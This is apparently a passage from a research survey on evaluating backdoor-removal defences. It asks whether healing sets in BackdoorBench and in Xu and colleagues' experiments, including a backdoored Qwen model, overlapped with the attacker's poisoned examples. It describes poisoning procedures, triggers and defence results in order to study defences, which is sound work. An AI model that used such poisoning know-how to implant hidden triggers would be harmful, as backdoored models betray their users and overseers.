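BackdoorBench is the most important case because many researchers compare their defences on it. Its attack program saves the backdoored network and the poisoned data, and a separate defence program loads them later.

BackdoorBench's user tutorial *Build Your Own Backdoor Attack* covers the first half. The program loads the official training set and selects the positions to poison, either as a share of the set or as an exact number of images. It then passes a copy of the dataset and the list of positions to a dataset class, which BackdoorBench's *Build Your Own Backdoor Dataset* explains. The class makes a triggered version of each listed image and stores it under the image's original position. During training, the program gets the triggered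 version for each position on the list and the ordinary image for every other position. The poisoned dataset is therefore the same length as the original, and the network never trains on the clean originals of the poisoned images. The attacker in ConFoc did not use this replacement design.

The template in BackdoorBench's *Build Your Own Backdoor Defense* loads the clean training set, wraps it in the same dataset class without a list of poisoned positions, and calls a function named `choose_index` to select the healing examples. The function receives the run's settings and the number of images in the dataset, but not the poisoned positions, and no later step removes the images at those positions. The 5% sample can therefore contain clean originals of poisoned images. The tutorials don't mention this, but it follows from reading them together.

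The expected overlap is easy to calculate. If the attacker poisons *m* of *N* training images and the defender draws *h* images at random from the same *N*, the healing set will contain on average

$$\frac{h\,m}{N}$$

clean originals. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and a healing set of 2,500, the five poisoning rates in the benchmark give the following numbers.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Expected clean originals in the healing set |
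|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 2.5 |
| 0.5% | 250 | 12.5 |
| 1% | 500 | 25 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 125 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 250 |

On average, the share of clean originals in the healing set equals the poisoning rate. At a 10% poisoning rate, the healing set would usually contain between about 220 and 280 clean originals. At 0.1%, there is roughly an 8% chance that it contains none.

These figures assume that the two draws are independent. Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* (2022), list a random seed of 0 for attacks and defences alike. A shared seed can produce unrelated samples or identical ones, depending on how each program uses its random numbers, so it is safer to count the overlap. The information needed for this is available. The defence template writes the positions of its healing images to a file, the poisoned dataset keeps its own list, and BackdoorBench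 offers the poisoned data and backdoored networks for download. With the attack results loaded as `result`, the check takes three lines:

```
healing  = set(np.loadtxt(log_dir + "index.txt", dtype=int))
poisoned = set(np.where(result["bd_train"].wrapped_dataset.poison_indicator == 1)[0])
print(len(healing & poisoned))
```

An experimenter could prevent the overlap by drawing the healing set only from images that the attacker did not poison, although the network would still have trained on those images. This is impossible for some attacks, because an attacker who controls the training process can add triggers batch by batch, so that an image is clean in one pass and triggered in the next. BackdoorBench notes that such attacks may leave no poisoned training set to save. Without a fixed list of poisoned images, the only way to guarantee separation is to remove the healing set before training.

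Clean-label attacks poison only images of the target class. On CIFAR-10 that class makes up 10% of the training set, so an attacker who poisons 10% of the training set alters every image in the class. Every target-class image in the healing set, about 250 of the 2,500, is then the clean original of a poisoned image.

Wu and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning against one clean-label attack at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, and found that it changed the network's response to triggered images much more at the higher rate. Before the defence, the backdoored network had classified 99% of the healing images correctly at 5% but only 92% at 10%. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavier poisoning makes the network fit clean data less well, so that fine-tuning has more to change. Most of the difference may arise because the network at 10% never trained on an unaltered picture of the target class, and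 so probably misclassified many of the 250 target-class images in the healing set. But it would do the same with target-class images from a separate holdout, so the comparison doesn't show whether reusing the clean originals had any effect of its own.

BackdoorBench keeps its healing data apart from its test images. It measures clean accuracy on the official test set and ASR on triggered copies of test images from outside the target class. Its template takes both measurements after every pass of training, so a defence could be tuned on the test data even though it does not train on them.

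The same 5% setting applies to plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD, Neural Cleanse and adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which deletes the neurons whose weights are most sensitive to small harmful changes. I-BAU and reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), which joined the benchmark later, also take a backdoored network and a subset of clean data as input.

Wu and colleagues call the 5% "validation data" in their 2022 settings and "5% training data" in their 2024 paper. In *Fine-Pruning*, the validation set was the one set that the attacker never had. A reader who knows that paper could easily assume that BackdoorBench's "validation data" are also separate from the training set.

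### A portion of the test set

Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has the network and a set of correctly labelled examples. They mention users who have validation data but no access to the original training data. In their own experiments, however, they used the training set to search for the trigger. Since the search works on clean images, it could use the clean originals of all the poisoned ones. The whole defence therefore used more clean data than the 10% sample for retraining.

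They also say the user can instead sample a small portion of the test set for the search, and report that the defence works similarly with training or test data. This suggests that the trigger search doesn't depend on images the network has already seen, though the same may not be true of defences that only fine-tune.

Test images have advantages as healing data because they usually come from the same source as the training images, but the attacker has never had them and the network has never trained on them. In GTSRB, they show different physical signs from the training images. Test images are also convenient when someone else has already trained the backdoored network on the full training set, leaving no unused training images.

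The disadvantage is that the experimenter must then leave these images out of the final test, including the triggered test set. If a healing image also appears there with a trigger, the defence has already trained on the same picture with its correct label. The experimenter should therefore divide the test set first and add triggers only to the part reserved for testing.

By the dataset sizes that Wu and colleagues list, a healing set equal to 5% of the training set, if drawn from the test set, would use a quarter of the test images in CIFAR-10, about 16% in GTSRB and half in Tiny ImageNet. This would make the ASR estimate only slightly less precise. With 9,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images, an ASR of 5% has a standard error of about 0.23 percentage points, which rises to about 0.27 if a quarter of those images are used for healing. On Tiny ImageNet, it would rise from about 0.22 to 0.31.

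Some datasets have no usable split. The creators of the Trojaning Attack had not specified which images were for training and which for testing for its two face networks, so Wang and colleagues chose 10,000 of the dataset's 2.6 million images at random as the test set. The original network may well have trained on many of them. With such data, an experimenter can keep the healing and test sets apart but can't be sure that either is new to the network.

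### What "5% clean data" can mean

Suppose three papers test a defence on CIFAR-10 with "5% clean data", and in each the attacker has replaced 10% of the training images with triggered versions. All three healing sets contain 2,500 correctly labelled images, but they can differ in the following ways.

| Source of the healing set | Images the network has trained on unaltered | Clean originals of poisoned images | Images entirely new to the network | Clean test images left |
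|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout cut before poisoning | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Clean version of the training set | About 2,250 | About 250 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Official test set | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 7,500 |

The first and third designs put the defence in nearly the same position. The second differs in two ways that could push the result in opposite directions. The network already classifies most of the familiar images correctly, so fine-tuning on them may change its weights very little. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be why fine-tuning works poorly at moderate poisoning rates. If so, a sample of the training set would make the defence look weaker than new images would. The clean originals, however, contradict what the network learned from the attacker's data and might make the defence look stronger. The net effect has to be measured, and a reader can't correct for it from the percentage alone.

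Healing-set percentages can refer to different totals. Li and colleagues tested NAD with 5% of the whole clean training set. In the ConFoc face experiments, 5% referred only to the photographs of the 40 people chosen. The full dataset covers 2,622 people, so the healing set was less than 0.1% of it.

Two implementations of the same defence can use data differently. According to Wu and colleagues' published settings, BackdoorBench runs both steps of Neural Cleanse on 5% of the data, and its general setting for defences is 100 passes on the smaller datasets, compared with one pass in the original. The benchmark's version therefore has less clean data for the search but probably much more training afterwards. If its results differ from the original's, these settings may be the reason rather than the method.

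Agreement with the original result is also weak evidence that the protocols match. Where a paper recommended no value for a setting, Wu and colleagues searched for one that gave accuracy and ASR similar to the published figures, which could compensate for a difference in the healing data. Comparisons within BackdoorBench are safer, because the defences in the table use the same amount of data from the same source. However, these comparisons show how the methods perform with a sample of the original training set, and the ranking could change for a defender who has only new images.

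### Clean data from outside the training set

Many defences assume access to clean training data, which Abad and colleagues consider unrealistic for publicly shared models. They list the move to same-distribution data from outside the training set as a challenge, their term for a shortcoming that needs further research. That seems too cautious for defences that only need a small set of labelled images. Fine-tuning, pruning and NAD can run unchanged on a holdout. The experimenter only has to remove the holdout before training the backdoored network, which on CIFAR-10 would reduce the training set from 50,000 images to 47,500. For a benchmark, the main difficulty is retraining, since Wu and colleagues report 11,492 pairs of attacks and defences built on existing networks. Using part of the test set as healing data would avoid retraining.

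The challenge is harder for defences that need more than a small sample. Some need the training set because they search it for poisoned examples, and others need additional models that the defender has to train. Abad and colleagues list auxiliary models and poisoned data among the resources that future defences should do without.

In their own experiments, they ran each defence under its own assumptions and did not impose a common threat model. This is a reasonable way to test whether published methods work as described, but some of the differences they found between defences may come from the data each one was allowed to use.

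## Healing on the examples that implanted the backdoor

An experiment with many clean originals in its healing set may overstate what a user with a downloaded model can achieve. How much it overstates this depends on the number of originals and what the network learns from each one.

### How many clean originals to expect

With random sampling, as in Wu and colleagues' BackdoorBench, a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 means that about 250 of 2,500 healing images are the clean originals of poisoned images. This assumes that the poisoned images replace their originals. If the attacker appends poisoned copies instead, a 10% rate requires 5,556 copies, and the expected number of originals in the healing set rises to about 278.

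An experimenter can bring the overlap to zero by removing the healing set before the attack, as Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava did with the traffic signs. A programming error can just as easily make it total. Suppose the attack shuffles the list of training images and poisons the first 2,500, and the defence later repeats the shuffle with the same seed:

```
rng = np.random.RandomState(seed)
poisoned = rng.permutation(50000)[:2500]

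rng = np.random.RandomState(seed)      # same seed, same shuffle
healing = rng.permutation(50000)[:2500]
```

The two lists are identical. If their sizes differed, the longer list would contain everything in the shorter one. Xu and colleagues made this kind of mistake in their work on clean control models, and their corrected results are the best available evidence on the effect of the overlap.

### What a clean original can teach the network

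Take a photograph of a frog that the attacker stamped with a white square and labelled "aeroplane". During healing the photograph comes back without the square and with the label "frog". How far this moves the weights depends on how wrong the network is about the plain picture. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the output for class *k* is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k,$$

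where $z_k$ is the network's score for the class, $p_k$ is the probability it assigns, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network already gives "frog" a probability of 0.99, the gradient for that class is −0.01. If it gives only 0.60, the gradient is −0.40, forty times as large.

When the attacker appends copies, the network has already trained on the plain frog with its correct label and probably classifies it with near certainty, so training on it again should change very little. In *Selective Amnesia*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) argue more generally that because a well-trained network has a small loss on its ordinary task, fine-tuning it on clean data for that task barely changes the weights and leaves the backdoor intact.

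Their remedy is to create large errors on purpose. The defender trains the network on clean images with random wrong labels, so that it forgets both the ordinary task and the backdoor, then restores the ordinary task with correct labels. With clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set, their measure of the gap between clean accuracy and ASR reached about 90%, compared with 50% to just over 70% for Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning and NAD. This result supports the link between large errors and forgetting, though random labels disturb the whole classifier and clean originals would not. If the argument holds for appended poison, a clean original should help the defence no more than any other training image, but this prediction is still a conjecture.

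When the attacker replaces the originals, the network never trains on the plain frog and has to classify it from what it learned about other frogs, as it would a test image. The networks that Xu and colleagues backdoored with BackdoorBench's BadNets attack had a clean accuracy of 91.6%. If clean originals behave like test images, such a network would misclassify about 21 out of 250, or 210 out of 2,500. It would make far fewer mistakes on pictures it had trained on. Clean originals, like any other new pictures, should therefore change the weights more than ordinary training images do.

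A clean original can have a special effect only if the network has memorised something about the picture itself. The network can fit the poisoned example by associating the white square or details of this particular frog with "aeroplane". Healing on the frog without the square directly corrects only the association with the frog.

An experiment in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) suggests that the trigger square accounts for most of the healing effect. A simple clean-label version of the BadNets attack mostly failed. Even at 25% poisoning, its success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. The network could classify these correctly labelled images by their ordinary content, so it had little need to rely on the trigger. When Turner and colleagues altered the images to make them harder to classify, the attack worked. In a standard attack, the content of the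 picture always conflicts with the assigned label, which leaves the trigger as the only consistent clue. By this reasoning, a correctly labelled frog without the square contradicts little of what the network learned from the attacker's data. But Turner and colleagues were studying attacks, so applying their result to healing is an inference.

The frog with the white square still on it and the label "frog" directly contradicts the backdoor. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested healing on such examples, which requires knowledge of the real trigger, and compared it with several defences that lack that knowledge. It then tried to restore the backdoor by retraining each healed network for five passes on 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned. Networks healed by ANP or feature shift tuning, a form of fine-tuning,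 had a low ASR at first, but retraining raised it by about 82 and 85 points on average, respectively. ASR stayed low in networks healed on triggered images with correct labels, as it did in networks that had never had a backdoor. Training against the real trigger thus removed something that healing on clean data left behind. The experiment did not test healing on clean originals, which are the attacker's pictures without the trigger, so it doesn't show where they would fall between the two.

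Some defenders can legitimately use the attacker's examples. *Poison as a Cure* (2019) describes a defence for a trainer who holds the suspect dataset. The defender searches the training data for poisoned images, restores their original labels and retrains the network on them. Using these images is part of the method and not a leak, because the defender has to find them first.

A backdoor can be removed even when the healing set contains no clean originals. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) gives the usual explanation, that a backdoor may fade during fine-tuning because the trigger never appears. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned a backdoored GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, on text unrelated to the attack. Fine-tuning on a collection of books reduced the attack success rate from 97% to 6%, its level before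 the attack, while fine-tuning on Wikipedia text reduced it only to 37%.

### An accidental total overlap

Xu and colleagues ran part of their study in BackdoorBench and part in their own code. In the CIFAR-10 experiments that used their own code, the attacker poisoned 5% of the training images and the defender received 5% as clean data, 2,500 images each. The program drew both sets from the same seeded random stream with the same call, so in every run the defence healed the network on exactly the 2,500 images that the attacker had relabelled, now with their correct labels. They found the mistake in an internal code review, gave the defender an independent random stream and reran all the affected experiments.

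Xu and colleagues count a removal as successful if it leaves an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% or less. Their main grid has 48 runs, which test six defence settings on each of eight separately trained backdoored networks. Successful removals fell from 47 to 37 after the correction. For fine-pruning limited to the last convolutional layer, they fell from 18 out of 32 to none, whatever share of the layer was pruned.

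All 11 failures in the corrected main grid came from the two mildest settings.

| Defence setting | Networks healed, out of 8, after the correction |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 8 |
| Fine-pruning, 10% of channels | 3 |
| Fine-pruning, 20% of channels | 8 |
| Fine-pruning, 30% of channels | 8 |
| Fine-pruning, 40% of channels | 8 |

A strong defence removed this backdoor with or without the leak, so an experimenter who tested only strong settings would not have noticed a difference in the success rate. The leak made weak defences look as good as strong ones.

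Their language-model experiments had a related fault. They implanted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, using 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of 51,699 instructions with answers. They gave 200 of the examples a rare trigger string and a fixed target answer. The defender then healed the model on the same 2,000 examples. The healing set therefore contained the clean originals of all 200 altered examples, along with 1,800 examples that the model had already trained on unaltered.

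Drawing the sets independently greatly reduced the overlap but did not eliminate it. The post-correction figures in the table below are expected numbers, calculated as for BackdoorBench.

| Experiment | Healing examples | Clean originals among them | Share of the attacker's examples covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, before | 2,500 | 2,500 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, after | 2,500 | About 125 | 5% |
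| Qwen, before | 2,000 | 200 | 100% |
| Qwen, after | 2,000 | About 8 | 4% |

The correction on CIFAR-10 therefore compares a healing set made entirely of clean originals with one that still contains a few, so neither set is a true holdout.

### What the cost estimate subtracts

The correction also changed an estimate of how much clean accuracy a defence costs because the network has a backdoor. Papers usually report the drop in the backdoored network's clean accuracy. Some of that drop has nothing to do with the backdoor, since retraining or pruning on a small set of examples can harm any network. Xu and colleagues therefore apply the same defence to a clean control model and subtract its loss:

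$$\text{extra cost} = (A_b - A_b') - (A_c - A_c').$$

Here $A_b$ and $A_b'$ are the clean accuracy of the backdoored network before and after the defence, and $A_c$ and $A_c'$ are the same figures for the control, which has no backdoor. In BackdoorBench's BadNets experiments, fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 1.01 points in the backdoored network and 0.13 in the control, a difference of 0.88. I-BAU harmed the control more, lowering its accuracy by 5.70 points compared with 3.85 for the backdoored network, a difference of −1.85.

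*Perturb and Recover* (2024) contains an independent example of such a control. It proposes a backdoor defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and also tests the defence on a CLIP model without a backdoor. That model's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 59.6% to 54.3%, a drop similar to that of the poisoned models. Without this test, readers could easily have attributed the poisoned models' whole drop to the removal of the backdoor.

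In Xu and colleagues' corrected CIFAR-10 grid, the backdoored networks lost 2.51 points on average and the controls lost 2.49, a difference of 0.02. For Qwen, they measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The backdoored models lost 11.46 points and the controls lost about 10.1, a difference of 1.37. The table shows the corrected results beside the earlier ones, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

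| Result | Same random stream | Independent draw |
|---|---|---|
| Successful removals, main CIFAR-10 grid | 47 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Successful removals, last-layer fine-pruning | 18 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Accuracy lost by backdoored networks, CIFAR-10 | 3.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Extra cost, CIFAR-10 | +1.05 (0.78 to 1.33) | +0.02 (−0.31 to 0.34) |
| Accuracy lost by backdoored models, Qwen | 8.8 points | 11.5 points |
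| Extra cost, Qwen | −0.24 (−1.45 to 0.98) | +1.37 (0.52 to 2.23) |

The CIFAR-10 loss of 2.8 points later became 2.51, when Xu and colleagues also repaired their fine-pruning code.

### Why the figures moved

Xu and colleagues say that healing on the attacker's own images makes removal "unusually cheap and unusually reliable". The success counts fit the claim about reliability, but the evidence for "unusually cheap" is mixed. When healing no longer used the attacker's examples, the estimated extra loss in performance rose for Qwen, which fits the claim. On CIFAR-10 it fell by about a point, so reusing the attacker's images had made the loss look larger there.

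One possible reason is that the leak affected the backdoored network and its control differently. The control had trained on the plain versions of all 2,500 healing images. The backdoored network had trained only on the triggered versions, assuming that the attacker replaced the originals, as Xu and colleagues' description implies. It would therefore have made larger errors during healing, changed more and lost more accuracy. After the correction, both networks had already trained on about 95% of the healing images, and they lost almost the same amount of accuracy. This is a conjecture, but it fits the fall in the backdoored networks' own accuracy loss from 3.4 to 2.8 points. The averages include only successful removals, and most of the runs that dropped out used the mildest settings, which reduced accuracy least, so their absence alone should have raised the average loss.

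The same reasoning casts doubt on the success counts. The original healing set differed from the corrected one in two ways: the attacker had used its images, and the network had never trained on them in unmodified form. If the mild defences worked because the unmodified images were new to the network, a user with new photographs might get results closer to 47 out of 48 than to 37. The corrected figures would then be too pessimistic for that user, even though they come from a sounder experiment.

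Xu and colleagues also fixed other parts of their code, including three mistakes in fine-pruning. Training after pruning had let the deleted channels grow back. In the last-layer version, the network had a shortcut around the pruned layer, so pruning changed almost nothing. A later normalisation step had also kept adding a constant to channels that should have output zero. Together these fixes lowered the extra cost on CIFAR-10 only from 0.04 to 0.02, so they explain almost none of its fall from 1.05.

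The pruning repairs can't explain the fine-tuning failures, because fine-tuning involves no pruning. At a learning rate of 0.02, fine-tuning failed on six of the eight networks after the correction. Before the correction there had been only one failure in the whole grid, so at least five of the six were new, provided the grid had the same settings both times. This is the most convincing evidence that the change of healing set mattered. The result for last-layer pruning is harder to interpret, because the repairs changed what that defence does and may account for some of the fall from 18 to 0.

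How the attacker trains the network can matter as much as which clean images the defender holds, so the zero doesn't mean that last-layer pruning fails in general. Xu and colleagues trained their backdoored networks for 40 passes at a learning rate of 0.1, while BackdoorBench uses 100 passes at 0.01. When Xu and colleagues trained three networks by BackdoorBench's recipe, last-layer pruning reduced the average ASR to 2%.

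A smaller share of clean originals may have little effect. Xu and colleagues also tested BackdoorBench's blended attack, whose trigger is a faint second picture mixed into the whole image. At the benchmark's 10% poisoning rate, about 250 of the 2,500 healing images should have been clean originals. Fine-tuning, NAD and fine-pruning failed on all eight networks, leaving an average ASR of 87.5%, 67.6% and 13.0% respectively. One clean original in ten was evidently not enough to make removal easy, but it may still have helped, since there was no comparison without the originals.

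The change of sign on Qwen is much weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 results. Xu and colleagues had deleted the original models and had to train new ones, so the two estimates come from different models, and their confidence intervals overlap. The later estimate also averages two defences with very different results, +2.77 points for fine-tuning and +0.17 for fine-pruning, and neither is clearly different from zero. The choice of healing examples adds noise too. Xu and colleagues separately tested Fine-mixing, a defence that blends a backdoored model's weights with those of the original pretrained model, using three healing sets of 2,000 examples drawn from the same source. The backdoored model lost 8.60 points with one set and gained 0.45 and 0.70 with the others. Given differences that large, a shift of 1.6 points between two sets of models is hard to attribute to the leak.

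Even without a leak, the extra accuracy loss reflects more than the removal of the backdoor, because the backdoored network usually starts out less accurate than its control. On the main CIFAR-10 grid the difference was 0.41 points. To measure the effect of such a gap alone, Xu and colleagues made clean networks slightly less accurate and applied the same defences to them. The apparent extra loss was −0.28 points for networks trained with 1% wrong labels and +0.01 for networks trained on less data. The gap can therefore distort the estimate by a few tenths of a point, which is too little to explain the change on CIFAR-10.

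### An experiment that would isolate the effect

No one seems to have published an experiment designed to measure the effect of clean originals. Such an experiment would need three kinds of image, and would change only the healing set while keeping the backdoored networks and defence settings fixed.

| Healing images | Plain version in training, replaced poison | Plain version in training, appended poison | Triggered version in training |
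|---|---|---|---|
| Held out before the attack | No | No | No |
| Ordinary training images | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clean originals | No | Yes | Yes |

If the attacker replaced the original images with poisoned copies, the experimenter should compare the clean originals with held-out images, because the network has not trained on a clean version of either. Comparing the originals with ordinary training images would mix the effect of the attack with the effect of the clean originals being new to the network, as the correction by Xu and colleagues did. If the attacker added poisoned copies and kept the originals, the experimenter should compare the clean originals with ordinary training images, because the network has trained on both.

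The CIFAR-10 partition described earlier has enough images for this. Its trojaning set contains 500 images from each of the nine non-target classes, so a healing set can include 250 clean originals from each. The target class needs 250 held-out images, which should be the same in every healing set. Otherwise the sets would differ in class balance as well as in origin. Mixtures with 5%, 10% and 50% clean originals would show whether the small overlaps from random sampling matter, or only the total overlap from a shared seed.

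The defence settings should include mild ones, because the strong ones in Xu and colleagues' grid succeeded on all eight networks even after the correction. The clean control models should go through the same defences with the same healing sets. The clean originals are ordinary training images for these models, so a change seen only in the backdoored network must involve the poison or the novelty of the images. The held-out set can be used to distinguish between the two. Another healing set, containing triggered images with their true labels, would give an upper limit on what the attacker's images can contribute.

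With eight backdoored networks, six settings and the three basic healing sets, the experiment requires 144 defence runs for each way of poisoning, and as many again for the controls. If clean originals and held-out images produced the same ASR under replaced poison, the failures that appeared after Xu and colleagues' correction would be due to the network's familiarity with the new healing images. If clean originals produced a lower ASR than held-out images, defences tested on benchmarks that sample from the whole clean training set would have an advantage that isn't available to a user with a downloaded model.

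## Healing on ordinary training data, and how much of it

Apart from a few clean originals, a healing set drawn at random from the training data consists of ordinary images that the attacker never altered. The network has already trained on them with their correct labels. They may make a defence look weaker than new images would, because the network has little left to learn from them. They may also make the defence look less harmful to the ordinary task, because training on familiar images disturbs that task less.

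### The gradient argument

A healing image changes the weights in proportion to the network's error on it. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.999 for a memorised image and 0.9 for a new one, the memorised image has about a hundredth of the effect, other things being equal. Zhu and colleagues argue that a well-trained network barely changes during clean fine-tuning, and their argument therefore applies most strongly to images from the network's own training set.

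Seen images can still weaken a backdoor if the network was unable to fit the clean and poisoned data perfectly at the same time. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, describe training on poisoned data as minimising $\alpha L_p + (1-\alpha)L_0$, where $L_p$ is the loss on triggered examples, $L_0$ the loss on clean ones and $\alpha$ the poisoning rate. At the minimum the two gradients cancel, which means that

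$$\nabla L_0 = -\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\nabla L_p .$$

The clean data still pull the weights away from the backdoor, and only the poisoned data hold them in place, so fine-tuning without the poisoned data moves the weights away from the backdoor. For strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues prove that enough fine-tuning on clean data brings the model as close as desired to the one it would have been without the attack, and that heavier poisoning requires more steps. But a large neural network can fit nearly every clean and poisoned example. Both gradients are then close to zero, so the clean data pull the weights only weakly.

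One way around this is to make the network misclassify familiar images again. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) found that at a 1% poisoning rate, plain fine-tuning left triggered images mixed with clean images of the target class in the network's internal representation. Resetting the last layer to random values before fine-tuning lowered the ASR by a further 36 points on average. A stricter version, which keeps the random layer fixed so that the earlier layers have to adapt, lowered it by 78 points.

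Familiarity alone doesn't determine whether healing works. Xu and colleagues ran BackdoorBench's fine-tuning, with 100 passes over 5% of the training data, on networks from two training recipes. Nearly all the healing images were familiar in both cases, but the fine-tuning removed the BadNets backdoor from all eleven networks trained with the benchmark's recipe and from only one of eight trained with Xu and colleagues' own recipe.

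### Familiar and new images compared

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues came close to testing healing on new images. They split the training data of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into halves. One half trained the initial, backdoored network, and the other supplied clean images for 15 later updates. The ASR of three attacks started at 99% or more and gradually fell. But they also changed the images at each update, rotating the digits slightly and shifting the hue of the photographs, to imitate real-world drift away from the training data. Without the updates, the initial network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 would have dropped from 92% to 74%. The images used for healing were therefore both unseen and altered, and the experiments did not compare them with updates on the first half.

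ConFoc's traffic-sign experiment also used new images, and plain retraining brought the ASR to zero, but those images showed traffic signs that were already in the network's training data.

In the language-model experiments that Xu and colleagues had to correct, the clean control models had first trained on the same 2,000 examples that the defence later used for healing. After the correction, the controls had already trained on only about 77 of the 2,000 healing examples. The accuracy they lost on the MMLU test rose from about 9.0 points to 10.1, as one would expect if familiar examples protect accuracy. However, the corrected experiments used different models, and when Xu and colleagues put five clean models from one recipe through the same defence, the losses ranged from 5.9 to 9.4 points. A difference of one point could therefore easily be chance.

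None of these studies compares healing on images the networks have already seen in training with healing on new ones, using the same backdoored networks and the same number of images and updates. Such a comparison may exist elsewhere. Without it, it is plausible that familiar images make removal look weak, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### From 1% to 100% of the training data

The evidence on the amount of healing data is much better. Xu and colleagues backdoored ten networks on CIFAR-10 and healed them with 1% to 100% of the clean training set. They used two defences, fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.02 and fine-pruning with 30% of the channels removed. Each defence made ten passes over its healing set, whatever the set's size. The table uses their usual limit of 5% ASR for a successful removal and shows the loss of clean accuracy for the control models.

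| Budget | Healing images | Fine-tuning: backdoors removed | Fine-tuning: points lost by controls | Fine-pruning: backdoors removed | Fine-pruning: points lost by controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 0 of 10 | 0.28 | 9 of 10 | 3.79 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 1 of 10 | 0.57 | 10 of 10 | 3.19 |
| 2.5% | 1,250 | 1 of 10 | 0.67 | 10 of 10 | 2.88 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 1 of 10 | 0.97 | 9 of 9 | 2.17 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1 of 10 | 1.06 | 9 of 9 | 1.72 |
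| 20% | 10,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.72 | 10 of 10 | 1.21 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 10 of 10 | −0.08 | 9 of 9 | 0.28 |

More data helped the two defences in different ways. Fine-pruning removed nearly every backdoor with every amount of clean data tested. Deleting 30% of the channels damages the network immediately, and the healing images then repair it, so a larger set mainly reduces the loss of accuracy. Using more data, with no other change, cut that loss from 3.79 points to 0.28. Five defence papers that Xu and colleagues audited reported losses over about the same range, from 0.2 to 3.6 points. Two papers that report different accuracy losses for fine-pruning may therefore differ only in how much clean data they used.

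Fine-tuning removed hardly any backdoors until the budget reached 20%. As the budget grew, the accuracy loss first rose and then fell. With 500 images, the network changed so little that it kept the backdoor and lost little accuracy. With a few thousand, it changed enough to overfit to the healing set, but usually not enough to lose the backdoor. With all 50,000, it trained on the full range of images again, and the controls ended up about as accurate as they had started.

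The number of passes was fixed, so a larger healing set also meant more updates. With batches of 128 images, ten passes over 500 images take 40 updates, and ten passes over 50,000 take 3,910. Some of the change in the network doesn't depend on the images, because the training also used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update even when the loss is zero. The results therefore don't show that fine-tuning needs 10,000 images to work.

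The attacker had poisoned 5% of the training set, so the number of clean originals also grew, from about 25 in a 1% healing set to all 2,500 in the full set. At every budget, the model had already trained on about 95% of the healing images, so the sweep can't show what effect the same number of new images would have had.

Other runs by Xu and colleagues show that the number of updates matters. With a budget of 5% and a learning rate of 0.01, ten passes left an average ASR of 86% on fourteen networks. A hundred passes left 37% on eight networks trained by the same recipe. Repeating the same few images weakened the backdoor considerably but removed it completely from only one of the eight.

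A higher learning rate can also make up for a lack of data, but it can lower clean accuracy. With 5% of the data and a rate of 0.05, fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all eight networks in the main grid, but they lost 4.28 points of clean accuracy. With all the data and a rate of 0.02, it removed the backdoor from all ten networks in the sweep, and their clean accuracy rose by 0.40 points. For this attack, a large healing set mattered less for removing the backdoor than for preserving accuracy.

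In a smaller sweep on Qwen, Xu and colleagues held the number of updates at 250 and varied the healing set from 250 to 4,000 examples. Every run removed the backdoor. The control's loss varied between 7.5 and 14.4 points, with no trend. The sweep used only one backdoored model, and training became unstable in two of the ten runs, so it is weak evidence on whether the size of the healing set matters once the number of updates is fixed. A vision experiment could answer the question with less compute by comparing 1,000 passes over 500 images with ten passes over 50,000.

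### A large healing set filtered from poisoned data

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also report a similar benefit from more data in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*. Their defender has a poisoned training set and no clean one. To filter out wrong labels, the defender discards the 20% of images whose labels the image-and-caption model CLIP rates least likely. The defender also discards the 20% on which the suspect network has the lowest loss after five passes of training, since networks tend to learn triggers quickly. The defender then uses the remaining data, about 70% of the training set, for healing.

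One study tested four existing defences against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 (44 combinations) and counted a defence as successful if the attack success rate (ASR) was 20% or less. One of the defences, mode connectivity repair (MCR), uses clean data to search for a clean network along a path between two versions of the model.

| Defence | 5% clean data | Filtered from the whole poisoned set | Filtered from 10% of the poisoned set |
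|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 4 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| ANP | 8 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| I-BAU | 7 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| MCR | 4 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Total | 23 of 44 | 35 of 44 | 25 of 44 |

With more data, the success rate rose from 52% to 80%, a gain of twelve successes, half of which came from MCR. The threshold is lenient, but under a stricter limit of 5% the number of successes still rose from 17 to 25. More data didn't help every defence. I-BAU gained only one success, its average ASR stayed just under 20%, and its ASR against one attack rose from 12.8% to 86.4%.

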